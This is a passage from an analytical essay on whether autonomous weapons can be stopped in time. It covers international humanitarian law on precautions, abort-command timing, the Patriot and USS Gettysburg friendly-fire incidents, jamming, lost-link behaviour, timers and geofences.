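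In its position paper (first published in October 2025; Sari cites the revised edition as 2026), the ICRC argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon needs no person after activation, they can only make that judgement beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when a human activated the weapon.

The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC accepts that nobody can do this for a weapon with few limits. It wants strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

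An attacker must take all feasible precautions, and a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor that narrows what triggers the weapon does not by itself satisfy that duty. Choosing an autonomous weapon also does not excuse the attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job and let someone intervene before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use the drone.

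Finally, the weapon's design must let the user monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. Otherwise, the weapon must have the self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and the backup mentioned earlier, so that it stops working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC's slightly softer proposal for a new treaty would require supervision and timely deactivation "to the maximum extent feasible", and self-destruction or self-neutralisation where these are not feasible.

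This fallback does not fit easily with the rest of the argument. The ICRC writes that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own, and cites the continuing duty to cancel as proof. Yet if nobody can contact the weapon, the attacker can rely only on instructions issued beforehand. A self-destruct timer removes the weapon when its mission is over, but the duty to cancel may arise during the mission. The ICRC must therefore rely on its requirement that civilians be absent, so its scheme depends on the exclusion-zone assumption more than its list of mechanisms suggests.

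The paper is also partly a proposal. The ICRC says its recommendations rest on existing law, but acknowledges that states disagree about which limits that law already contains.

### The argument that existing law permits more

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College, agree with the ICRC that Article 57 applies in full to autonomous weapons, but disagree about how much discretion "feasible" gives the commander. They treat the order to use the weapon as the decisive moment, and ask whether a reasonable commander who knew the weapon's abilities and the surroundings would have given it. They do not think the law requires people or machines to be perfect.

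They expect people to exercise this judgement through the weapon's settings. Before launch, someone fixes how much doubt about a target, or how much expected harm to civilians, will make the weapon hold fire or prompt an operator for guidance. They suggest, for example, that a limit of one civilian harmed in an attack on an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. They say future operators might change these settings remotely, for example in response to a report of displaced civilians in the area.

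They recognise that their case weakens the longer it is since a person last programmed the weapon, because the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows and the decision to use it generally becomes less reasonable. They say that where the enemy jams communications, or the weapon works underwater, commanders should assume that launch is their last chance to exercise judgement. They do not conclude that such use is unlawful, only that the commander must take this limit into account. They also wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had left the drawing board, although the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, fits the usual definition and was already in service. Their argument about reasonableness does not depend on that claim, but they based their confidence in adjustable settings on weapons that did not yet exist.

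Sari disputes an earlier step in the ICRC's argument, denying that anyone can finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated. The paper divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one so judged. An officer who decides at 8.00 that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets has not established whether the object in front of the sensor at 11.04 is a launcher or a lorry, and the duty to verify applies to that object. Nor can anyone finish weighing civilian harm against military advantage at activation, because nobody can estimate who will be near a target that the weapon has not yet found.

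Part of the duty must therefore be carried out after activation, and Sari sees three ways to do this. The weapon can send what it senses to a person who decides, which slows the weapon down. Its software can make the assessment, although current systems are not good enough to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or its designers can program it to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful.

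According to Sari, this leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If only people may make the legal assessments, and one of them cannot be made until the weapon has found its target, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. To avoid it, Sari argues, the ICRC must give up its claim that such assessments can never be left to a machine.

The ICRC could reply that Article 57 requires what is feasible, not certainty, and that if nothing but a warship in a small area could match the profile, the officer has arguably verified whatever the weapon will hit. That argument holds as long as the area stays as the officer believed it to be. When it does not, Sari's account is more accurate, because the duty to verify continues and the judgement made at 8.00 no longer satisfies it. Sari is more permissive than the ICRC about who or what may do the verifying,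 but less willing to accept that anyone can complete it in advance.

### The convoy

Whether the officer acted lawfully depends first on what was foreseeable at 8.00. Suppose the main road out of a town under bombardment runs through the district. Refugees would then be likely to pass through, and their trucks could resemble troop carriers. The ICRC gives almost this example of an indiscriminate attack, in which a weapon is activated against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On its view, the officer would have broken the law at 8.00 even if the convoy had turned back. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably also find the order unlawful, because it was unreasonable, unless the weapon's sensors were good enough to tell the vehicles apart.

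Now suppose that the road was impassable, nobody had reason to expect traffic, and the convoy came across the fields. If an operator watching a video feed recognises the buses, all these writers would require the operator to stop the attack. The case is harder if the picture is unclear. Sari shows that states differ in how certain they require an attacker to be. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. If the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that the trucks are military, the Norwegian standard would allow the strike, and the French and Spanish standards probably would not.

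The convoy might also drive past a real troop carrier. The weapon would then have a lawful target, and the operator would have to weigh destroying it against the expected harm to the passengers. With a limit of one civilian per vehicle, in the style of Schmitt and Thurnher, the weapon would hold its fire for a bus carrying 30 people inside the blast radius, if it could count them, but not for a single cyclist.

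Suppose next that the enemy jams the link at 10.30. If jamming was likely, Schmitt and Thurnher would have expected the officer to treat 8.00 as the last chance to decide, and to be correspondingly cautious. A munition that destroyed itself at 14.00 would provide the ICRC's fallback, but about three hours too late for the leading truck. A stricter time limit, which the ICRC also wants, would have helped more, because a munition allowed to search for only one hour would have stopped at 9.20. Sari's third option, programmed disengagement, needs no link, but it needs software that breaks off the attack when it detects a line of slow vehicles, even though each of them looks like a target.

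If the munition never had a link, the main legal issue becomes the choice of weapon, and the two camps largely agree on it. The ICRC's view is that the officer may have had to use a weapon that allowed intervention, if one was feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher, who are at least as firm, hold that using an autonomous weapon is forbidden if a human-controlled one would be expected to harm fewer civilians without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. An officer who had a recallable drone ready to launch would have no good defence for using the autonomous munition.

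If there was no such drone and the convoy was unforeseeable, Schmitt and Thurnher would find no violation when the munition hits the truck. The ICRC might not find one either, provided the munition met the ICRC's conditions on design and use. The passengers would keep their legal protection throughout, but nobody could act on that protection after 8.00.

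## Can an operator call the weapon off in time?

If the munition in the convoy example had kept a working radio link, an operator could have sent it an abort command. Saving the leading truck would still have required several steps before impact. Someone would have had to notice that the area had changed and recognise what the change meant. Someone with the authority to stop the attack would then have had to decide to stop it and send the order. The weapon would have had to receive the order, check that it was genuine, and still be able to turn away.

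In an illustrative case, a munition flying at 75 m/s is 1,500 m from an enemy vehicle when a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. That leaves 1,500 / 75 = 20 seconds before impact.

| Step | Operator may stop the attack alone | Operator must ask a superior |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus | 5 s | 5 s |
| Recognise that it carries civilians | 4 s | 4 s |
| Decide, with authority to stop | 1 s | 11 s |
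| Send the order | 1 s | 1 s |
| Receive and authenticate it | 1 s | 1 s |
| Turn away | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 15 s | 25 s |

If an operator can act alone, the stop order reaches the munition after 12 seconds, when it is still 600 m away. If the operator has to ask a superior first, the munition hits two seconds before the order would have reached it. An army can save the ten seconds spent asking, without new equipment, by letting any operator stop an attack even if only a senior officer may start one. This leads to more false stops, because a nervous junior operator can then call off a lawful and urgent attack.

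Even the faster sequence takes 15 seconds, or 1,125 m of flight, so it cannot save a bus that arrives when the munition is closer than that. In the convoy example, the munition selected the truck 15 seconds before hitting it. An operator who heard of the danger only at that moment would have had no margin, whereas one watching the whole district had more than four minutes after the convoy drove in. An abort command is therefore much more useful while the weapon is still searching than during its final approach, provided someone is watching the area and not just the target.

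An operator who supervises several weapons at once can quickly run out of time to stop one of them. With ten video feeds and three seconds on each, the operator returns to each feed every 30 seconds. If a bus appears at a random moment, it takes about 12 seconds on average for the operator to look at the feed that shows it. The time budget above had five seconds to spare, so the order to stop would come too late in nearly three out of four cases.

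### When the weapon can no longer turn away

Every moving weapon has a point of no return, which depends mostly on how sharply it can turn. In this example, the same munition is heading straight for its target at 75 m/s and has to miss it by at least 50 m. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, its tightest turn has a radius *R* = *v*²/*a* = 75²/20, or about 281 m. When it starts this turn at a distance *s* from the target, its closest approach is √(*s*² + *R*²) − *R*. For a 50 m miss, *s* has to be 175 m, which the munition reaches 2.3 seconds before impact. The three seconds in the budget cover this turn and a short delay in the steering.

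A munition that can accelerate at only 5 m/s² would need 4.5 seconds. Speed makes little difference to the time. At 150 m/s and the original 20 m/s², the munition must begin its turn at 339 m instead of 175 m, but it covers that distance in the same 2.3 seconds. A dive requires more warning because the munition must also avoid the ground. In a vertical dive at 75 m/s, it must start levelling out at a height of 281 m, 3.75 seconds before it would hit the ground, so three seconds would not be enough.

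A weapon that cannot turn in time might still destroy itself or disarm its fuze. Self-destruction takes less time than a turn, but the fragments keep moving towards the bus. A disarmed munition still travels at 270 km/h and hits whatever is in front of it.

For a weapon without a receiver, the point of no return is the launch itself.

### Weapons that can obey, and the orders they get

Several manufacturers advertise an abort function for their loitering munitions. Israel Aerospace Industries says the operator of its Harop can break off an attack and try again later. AeroVironment, an American company, calls the same feature "wave-off" on its Switchblade munitions, and UVision of Israel offers it on the Hero series. These makers' descriptions do not establish how often an abort succeeds when an enemy is jamming the link. An operator usually guides these munitions through a camera, so the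 person who can abort is already looking at the target. The original Harpy, however, is a fire-and-forget weapon that nobody steers after launch.

Air-defence crews have standard orders for stopping an attack. US and NATO doctrine distinguishes three of them partly by what happens to missiles already in flight:

- "Cease engagement" tells a crew to stop the firing sequence against a particular target, often so that it can switch to a more urgent one. Missiles in flight continue to the target.
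- "Cease fire" tells a crew to stop firing at an aircraft but to keep tracking it. Missiles in flight again continue.
- "Hold fire" is the emergency order. The crew must stop firing and must also keep missiles in flight from reaching the target, normally by destroying them, if the equipment allows it.

Only "hold fire" is an order to stop a missile already in flight. Under the official definition, "cease fire" lets the missile continue, so an officer who shouts "cease fire" on seeing one chase a friendly jet has left it free to hit the jet.

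A failed test showed that a ship can stop some interceptors in flight. In June 2017, the US Navy fired an SM-3, a ship-launched missile that intercepts ballistic missiles, at a practice target. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017), which draws on a Defense News report, a sailor running the data link wrongly marked the target as friendly, and this set off the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The review was still under way at the time, but the head of the Missile Defense Agency had ruled out the interceptor and the ship's combat system as the root cause.

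In a war, this would have been a false stop that let a ballistic missile through. The abort sequence was short because the sailor only had to change the target's label to destroy the interceptor, without giving a separate order. A system built this way stops quickly whether the new label is right or wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

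A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was changing. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had. The board also criticised training that taught crews to recognise generic threats but did little to teach them to spot false alarms.

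On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and the missiles fired at the jet killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in the campaign alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The same effect appeared in the earlier example, where non-targets crowded into an area with few real targets.

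A better abort link would not have helped much in the Tornado case. The crew had a minute before launch, but they believed the computer's label throughout, so they had no reason to stop the missile after launch either.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The cruiser's captain decided to fire, so the weapon did not choose its own target, but the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the attempt to stop the shooting.

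The cruiser's crew believed the jets were anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists what went wrong at about the same time. The watch in the ship's combat information centre was changing shift. A helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the main radar. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft malfunctioned, and so did the radar of an early-warning plane overhead. The new watch did not know about the identification fault, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Observers aboard also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

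Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline in Greenwich time. The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. The two men in the first jet saw a missile rise from the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, but ejected when it turned towards them. Also at 11.25, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on what the system had earlier labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

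For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer then supervising the strike group's operations, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

The first two steps of the abort sequence had therefore happened within about a minute. The friendly symbols were on a screen, and somebody under fire had explained over the radio what was wrong. The sequence failed in the middle, where a person with authority has to turn this knowledge into an order. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators similarly found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stepped in to stop the second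 shot.

Stopping that second shot would not have required an in-flight abort. The crew of the second jet saw the first one explode before the ship launched the missile aimed at them, so an order given in between would have kept that missile in its launcher. The order would have had to come very fast, since the whole interval was about a minute.

What happened to the second missile is less clear. The crew said that they lit their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their jet shake as it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The missile then exploded in the water. The Aviationist puts the miss at 100 feet (about 30 m). The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", but does not say who or what deactivated it. The ship's crew could in principle have done so. The missile was an SM-2, which near the end of its flight needs the ship to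 keep a radar beam pointed at the target, so switching off the beam would have left it without guidance. But the published findings, which the Navy heavily redacted, do not establish that anyone did this. The pilot's acceleration and the missile's burnt-out motor may be enough to explain the miss, so it is poor evidence that an abort worked.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also blamed the preparation. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The abort sequence depends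 on this habit because the person who notices the problem may be, as here, a lawyer with no part in the firing.

Two losses in 2026 may eventually add to this evidence, but investigators have not yet published an account of either that could show whether anyone tried to stop the attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three fighters on 1 March to Kuwaiti air defences and left the cause open. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down, but The War Zone could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. It would help to know how far apart the three fighters were shot down, because a prompt order after the first might have saved the other two.

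On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Iran claims that the strike was deliberate but has offered no public evidence, according to Pavithran's *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (2026). The US military had not disclosed the sequence of events or confirmed that a missile hit the jet.

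### Believing the label

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews each believed a label that was wrong. The Navy's investigators faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Marine Corps Times quotes their finding of an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification equipment were working. The crew had reason to doubt both, because the data link had been down for about three hours that evening and the identification equipment had been failing for weeks.

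Over-trust interferes with the second step of the abort sequence. An operator who sees vehicles enter the area, next to a label reading "troop carrier", will probably take them for targets and see no need to stop the weapon, so slowing it down would not help. A second source of information, such as a separate surveillance drone or a radio call from the people in the vehicles, might help if the operator is willing to believe it over the label. A plain warning that the identification equipment has failed would also help, because an aircraft's failure to reply means very little when the device that listens for replies is broken.

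Training operators to distrust the machine is also risky, because they may dismiss a real threat. The watch on the USS Stark made that mistake. Crews need to know when the system tends to be wrong, which is harder to teach than general trust or distrust.

In 2018 CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, argued from such errors that the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons put too much faith in human control over the final decision to fire. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, even though people were pulling the triggers. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it believed it was preventing an attack.

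CNA thinks control works best when it extends over the whole targeting process, with as many of the difficult judgements as possible made early. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan gave more thought to civilians when it planned operations. For example, it studied normal daily life in an area so that troops could tell when something was unusual. CNA found that such measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions.

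The Gettysburg case supports CNA on the main point. Better joint training, a shared flight plan and working identification equipment would probably have prevented the first shot, while a faster abort might not have. But CNA's evidence concerns people who misjudged what was in front of them at the time. If a convoy drives into a district three hours after activation, the planners' assessment may have been correct when they made it but is now out of date. Careful planning makes such surprises rarer, but operators still need an abort command for those that remain. That command can't make up for a plan that relies on the operator to catch everything in the last 20 seconds.

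### Jamming

The abort command has to reach the weapon by radio when the weapon is close to the enemy, who can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the weapon and an equally powerful jammer is 500 m from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal is 20² = 400 times stronger. The link also tends to fail as a low-flying drone descends, because hills and buildings block its line of sight to the operator. Both effects are worst during the final approach, when the operator has the least time to call off the attack.

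Engineers can make an abort command much harder to jam than a video feed. Video may need 5 million bits per second, while an authenticated order to stop might need 100 bits in total. A transmitter that takes a full second to send those 100 bits puts 50,000 times more energy into each bit than a transmitter of the same power sending video. That could more than offset the jammer's advantage in this example, although it would take up another second of the time available to stop the weapon. The operator might then be able to stop a munition whose video no longer gets through, but would have to learn about the civilians from another source.

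The weapon must authenticate an abort order, because an enemy who could forge one could switch the weapon off. But authentication can make a genuine order fail, for example if the operator and the munition hold different code keys.

In Ukraine, where both armies jam drones heavily, developers have moved part of the pilot's job into the drone. The pilot picks a target on the video, and a small computer then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link to the pilot drops. A person has chosen the target, so this is not yet an autonomous weapon, but the pilot can no longer call it off if a child runs up to the target after the link is lost. If the computer also found the target, the drone would not need a link during the search either. Both changes make the weapon more useful under jamming, when an abort command is least dependable, but they also lengthen the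 part of the flight in which nobody can stop it.

Drones can withstand jamming without becoming autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and can break off the attack until the drone can no longer turn away in time. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or snap, and a munition that circles over a district for hours could hardly use one.

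### What the weapon does when the link is gone

Designers can give a weapon one of four basic lost-link behaviours or combine them, for instance by having it circle for ten minutes and then fly home.

| Lost-link behaviour | If civilians have entered the area | If the attack is still lawful | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile | The attack goes ahead | Nobody can correct a mistake |
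| Return | The weapon leaves them alone | The attack is lost, but the weapon may be reusable | It needs fuel and working navigation, and brings a live warhead home |
| Loiter without attacking | They are safe while it waits | The attack can resume if the link comes back | Its fuel or battery runs out, and it then needs another plan |
| Disarm | The weapon cannot attack them, but may fall on them | The attack is lost for good | It leaves explosives on the ground |

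A weapon designed to "continue" may carry on towards a target that a person has already chosen, much as an ordinary guided missile does, or it may keep searching for targets of its own, which puts far more people at risk.

For the other three behaviours, the weapon needs to know that it has lost the link. Silence alone is ambiguous, because the operator may have nothing to send. To resolve this, the operator's station can transmit a short "permission" signal every second, and the weapon can stop attacking when several in a row fail to arrive. Requiring more losses in a row reduces false stops but increases missed ones. Suppose that one signal in ten gets lost at random. A weapon that stops after three losses in a row has about an 80% chance of at least one false stop in a 30-minute flight. If it waits for six, the chance falls to about 0.2%, but it can attack without permission for three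 more seconds. Real interference comes in bursts, so the actual rate of false stops would be higher, and an enemy can also cause false stops on purpose.

Commanders have a strong reason to prefer a munition that continues its mission after losing contact with its operator. If it disarms instead, a jammer that costs less than the munition could defeat every one that comes near, and an army that expects heavy jamming may decide that such a weapon is not worth buying. The argument for continuing is strongest where the target could only be military, such as a warship well away from shipping lanes. If the weapon continues toward a road that refugees might use, their safety depends only on the limits of time and place that the user set beforehand and on the weapon's own sensors.

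In the convoy example, the enemy jams the link at 10.30, half an hour before the civilians arrive. If the munition is set to continue after losing the link, it hits the leading truck at 11.04. If it is set to return, it leaves the district before the convoy enters, and if it is set to loiter without attacking, the trucks pass beneath it. Returning and loitering don't require anyone to notice the convoy. But if the link had stayed up while the operator was looking at another screen, the permission signals would have kept arriving, and the munition would have hit the truck whatever its lost-link setting.

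## Can limits of time and place switch the weapon off without an operator?

A weapon can also stop when it reaches a limit set before launch. Such limits need no radio link, so an enemy cannot remove them by jamming the operator's signals. US policy calls for limits on time and area. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people already fix a loitering weapon's flight time, area and category of target in advance.

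| Limit | What the weapon measures | What happens at the limit | Which failure of the zone it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Time since launch, or since the search began | The weapon stops attacking and may destroy itself | All of them, but only by ending the danger sooner |
| Geofence | Its own position | It holds fire, turns back or destroys itself | The weapon leaving the area |
| Attack cap | How many attacks it has made | It stops attacking | All of them, but only after the permitted attacks |
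| Restricted target list | How well an object matches the permitted types | It ignores everything else | Arrivals that do not resemble the permitted targets |
| Fuel or battery | Nothing, since the energy simply runs out | The engine or the electronics stop, and the explosive remains | All of them, eventually |

A geofence does nothing for civilians who walk into the area, because the weapon is still where it should be.

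A loitering munition that explodes when it attacks has a built-in cap of one attack, whereas a sentry gun can fire until its ammunition runs out. In the earlier example, where one target and 99 other objects pass a sensor, an uncapped weapon makes about two wrong attacks on average. If the objects arrive in random order, a cap of one attack cuts this to about 0.6. It also cuts the expected attacks on the real target from 0.95 to about 0.4, because the weapon has often used its one attack before the target passes.

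Users can also program a no-strike list. Boulanin and colleagues give schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be as examples. Someone must map these places beforehand, so the list does not protect a convoy of refugees that later moves into the area. Each entry is a small geofence that keeps attacks out instead of in, so it fails whenever the weapon miscalculates its position. Restricting the type of target gives better protection to people and vehicles that arrive after the mapping. A munition that attacks only working air-defence radars will not attack a bus, though it is no use to an army that wants to hit troop carriers.

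Fuel limits a weapon's running time and range only very loosely. In May 2026, fishermen found a six-metre naval drone against the rocks of the Greek island of Lefkada with its engine still running. They towed it into a small harbour without knowing that it carried 100 kg of explosives, according to tportal's *Na grčkom otoku zaglavio pomorski dron pun eksploziva*. It resembled the Ukrainian Magura V3, and Ukraine later apologised to Greece, as Ciobanu reports in *Ucraina oferă scuze Greciei* (2026). The Magura V3 can travel for up to 60 hours and reach about 80 km/h, according to Antena 3's *Ancheta dronei găsite în Grecia de un pescar se complică*. Even at an average of 20 km/h, it would cover 1,200 km in that time. Operators steer such drones remotely, so this one was probably not autonomous, but an autonomous weapon with the same tank could have gone just as far.

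### What a shorter timer buys

Suppose, for illustration, that non-targets enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance of at least one entry in *T* hours is then 1 − e^(−*T*/10).

| Weapon active for | Chance of at least one entry | Average exposure of non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 10% | 0.05 hours |
| 6 hours | about 45% | 1.8 hours |
| 24 hours | about 91% | 28.8 hours |

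The figures in the last column apply if anyone who enters stays until the timer stops the weapon. On average, an entry happens halfway through the time limit, so the expected exposure is *T*/10 entries times *T*/2 hours, or *T*²/20. Cutting the limit from six hours to one reduces the chance of an entry by a factor of nearly five and the expected exposure by a factor of 36.

An army that still wants six hours of coverage could launch six one-hour munitions in a row. If nobody checks the area between launches, this achieves nothing, because a family that arrives in the first hour is exposed to all the later munitions. If someone checks reliably before each launch, and doesn't launch while anybody is there, the total exposure is at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 hours. Most of the benefit of a short timer therefore comes from requiring a new check before each launch.

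Real arrivals are also less evenly spread than this. Shelling or a ceasefire can put hundreds of people on one road within an hour, so a week with few arrivals is weak evidence that few people will arrive the next morning. If residents never left, the chance that a non-target is present is 100% from the first minute, however short the timer.

### Constanța

On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukrainian forces lost contact with four Sargan-3000 naval drones near Sevastopol that were heading for the eastern Black Sea. The drones were about 250 km from the Romanian coast at the time. Ukraine suspected Russian electronic warfare, according to *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026).

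Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la Constanța* gives a timeline of the next day. At 6.20 a.m., Romania's maritime coordination centre reported an object floating near berth 78 in the port of Constanța. At 9.54, the Ukrainian navy warned the Romanians that the four drones would blow themselves up, and told them the programmed interval. The navy had no link to the drones, so it could not cancel the self-destruct command. The drone at the berth exploded at 10.27, and the other three exploded outside the port by about 1 p.m. There were no casualties, although the berth is near an oil terminal, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026).

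All four mechanisms worked, but the one at berth 78 set off an explosion in Romania's largest port because its timer ran regardless of where the drone was. The drone's engine had presumably kept running after contact broke. The Ukrainian navy said that the drone had drifted to the port, but even if contact broke at noon, it covered 250 km in little more than 18 hours. That is nearly 14 km/h, much faster than a current would carry it. A rule that cut the engine when the link failed would probably have kept the explosive well out to sea.

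One advantage of the preset time was that anyone who knew it could predict the explosion without contacting the drone. The Romanians used the 33 minutes between the warning and the blast to clear the berth. They would have had much longer if the warning had come when the link failed.

Romania then asked for what amounts to a geofence. Its defence minister, Radu Miruță, wanted naval drones to destroy themselves 12 nautical miles (22 km) from Romanian territorial waters, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Romania wants Ukrainian naval drones to self-detonate when nearing its territorial waters*. Digi24's *Ucraina a transmis clarificări despre drona care a intrat în Portul Constanța* quotes the ministry's formal request that they do so in a safe area, whatever had brought them there. By July, Miruță also wanted a check that no critical infrastructure was nearby, according to Moldovan's *Radu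 Miruță* (2026). All of these rules require the drone to measure its position correctly after interference strong enough to cut its link.

### Where is the boundary?

Most weapons with a geofence calculate their position from satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location, and the receiver uses the delays to work out its distance from at least four satellites. The signals come from about 20,000 km away and are very weak when they arrive, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026) reports that Russia has repeatedly jammed signals in this way across the Baltic region, and has also repeatedly sent false ones, which is called spoofing.

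Under jamming, a weapon can fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates its position by adding up its measured speed and direction since its last known position. Small errors therefore accumulate. If the error is 2% of the distance travelled, a safety margin of 1 km is used up after 50 km. At the 75 m/s assumed earlier, a munition flies that far in 11 minutes, but the one in the convoy example could search for more than five hours. Circling over one district cancels some of the errors but not the effect of wind, which pushes the munition the same way throughout. Even an unmeasured wind of 1 m/s would use up the margin in about 17 minutes.

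Spoofing is harder to deal with, because the calculated position can be badly wrong while the calculated uncertainty stays small. Designers can compare the satellite position with dead reckoning and reject any sudden jump, but an enemy can shift the false position slowly. If the comparison has to tolerate a 2% disagreement, the enemy can push the munition off course by 1.5 m for every 75 m it flies, and again use up the margin in 11 minutes. The enemy can also cause a false stop by making a munition inside its boundary calculate that it is outside.

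Navigation has gone wrong on real flights during Ukraine's attacks on ports in north-western Russia. Within about 48 hours in March 2026, one Ukrainian drone hit a power station chimney in Estonia, another exploded in Latvia and a third crashed in Lithuania (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). In May, a drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a Ukrainian official blamed spoofing (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings*, 2026).

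ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent thousands of drones at targets near Estonia and that 39 of them entered the country's airspace, most for a few minutes. Six came down there. Less than 2% of the drones entered Estonia, but the campaign was so large that this still meant dozens of incursions.

Nobody has established how much of this was due to interference. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects the drones on purpose, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. Military Times considered it equally possible that the diversions were a by-product of Russia's efforts to protect its ports, and noted that flights of up to 1,000 km magnify small errors. A drone navigating by dead reckoning alone with a 2% error would be 20 km off course after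 1,000 km. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, says wrong settings, technical faults and Russian anti-aircraft fire are also possible causes.

People chose these drones' targets, so the drones are evidence about navigation, not autonomous targeting. A weapon that selects its own targets might need only a few minutes across a border to find something that matches its target profile. ERR News reports that Estonia's radars detect objects flying below 100 m only intermittently, so observers on the ground may not notice the weapon in time to warn anyone.

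### Weapons that can attack while lost

A drone that flies to a set of coordinates usually misses if its calculated position is wrong. But a munition that finds a truck with its own camera can hit it anywhere, even 10 km outside its geofence. The terminal guidance that Ukrainian developers have added to drones similarly makes the final approach less dependent on satellite signals, although the pilot chooses the target, so a lost drone doesn't pick one for itself.

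*Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that has succeeded in combat and automates 95% of the work of intercepting a Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses. An interceptor that strays a little is unlikely to mistake a bus for a drone. If engineers gave a similar degree of autonomy to a munition that hunts vehicles, jamming would no longer stop it from attacking, but could still disable its geofence.

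### Three ways to protect a geofence

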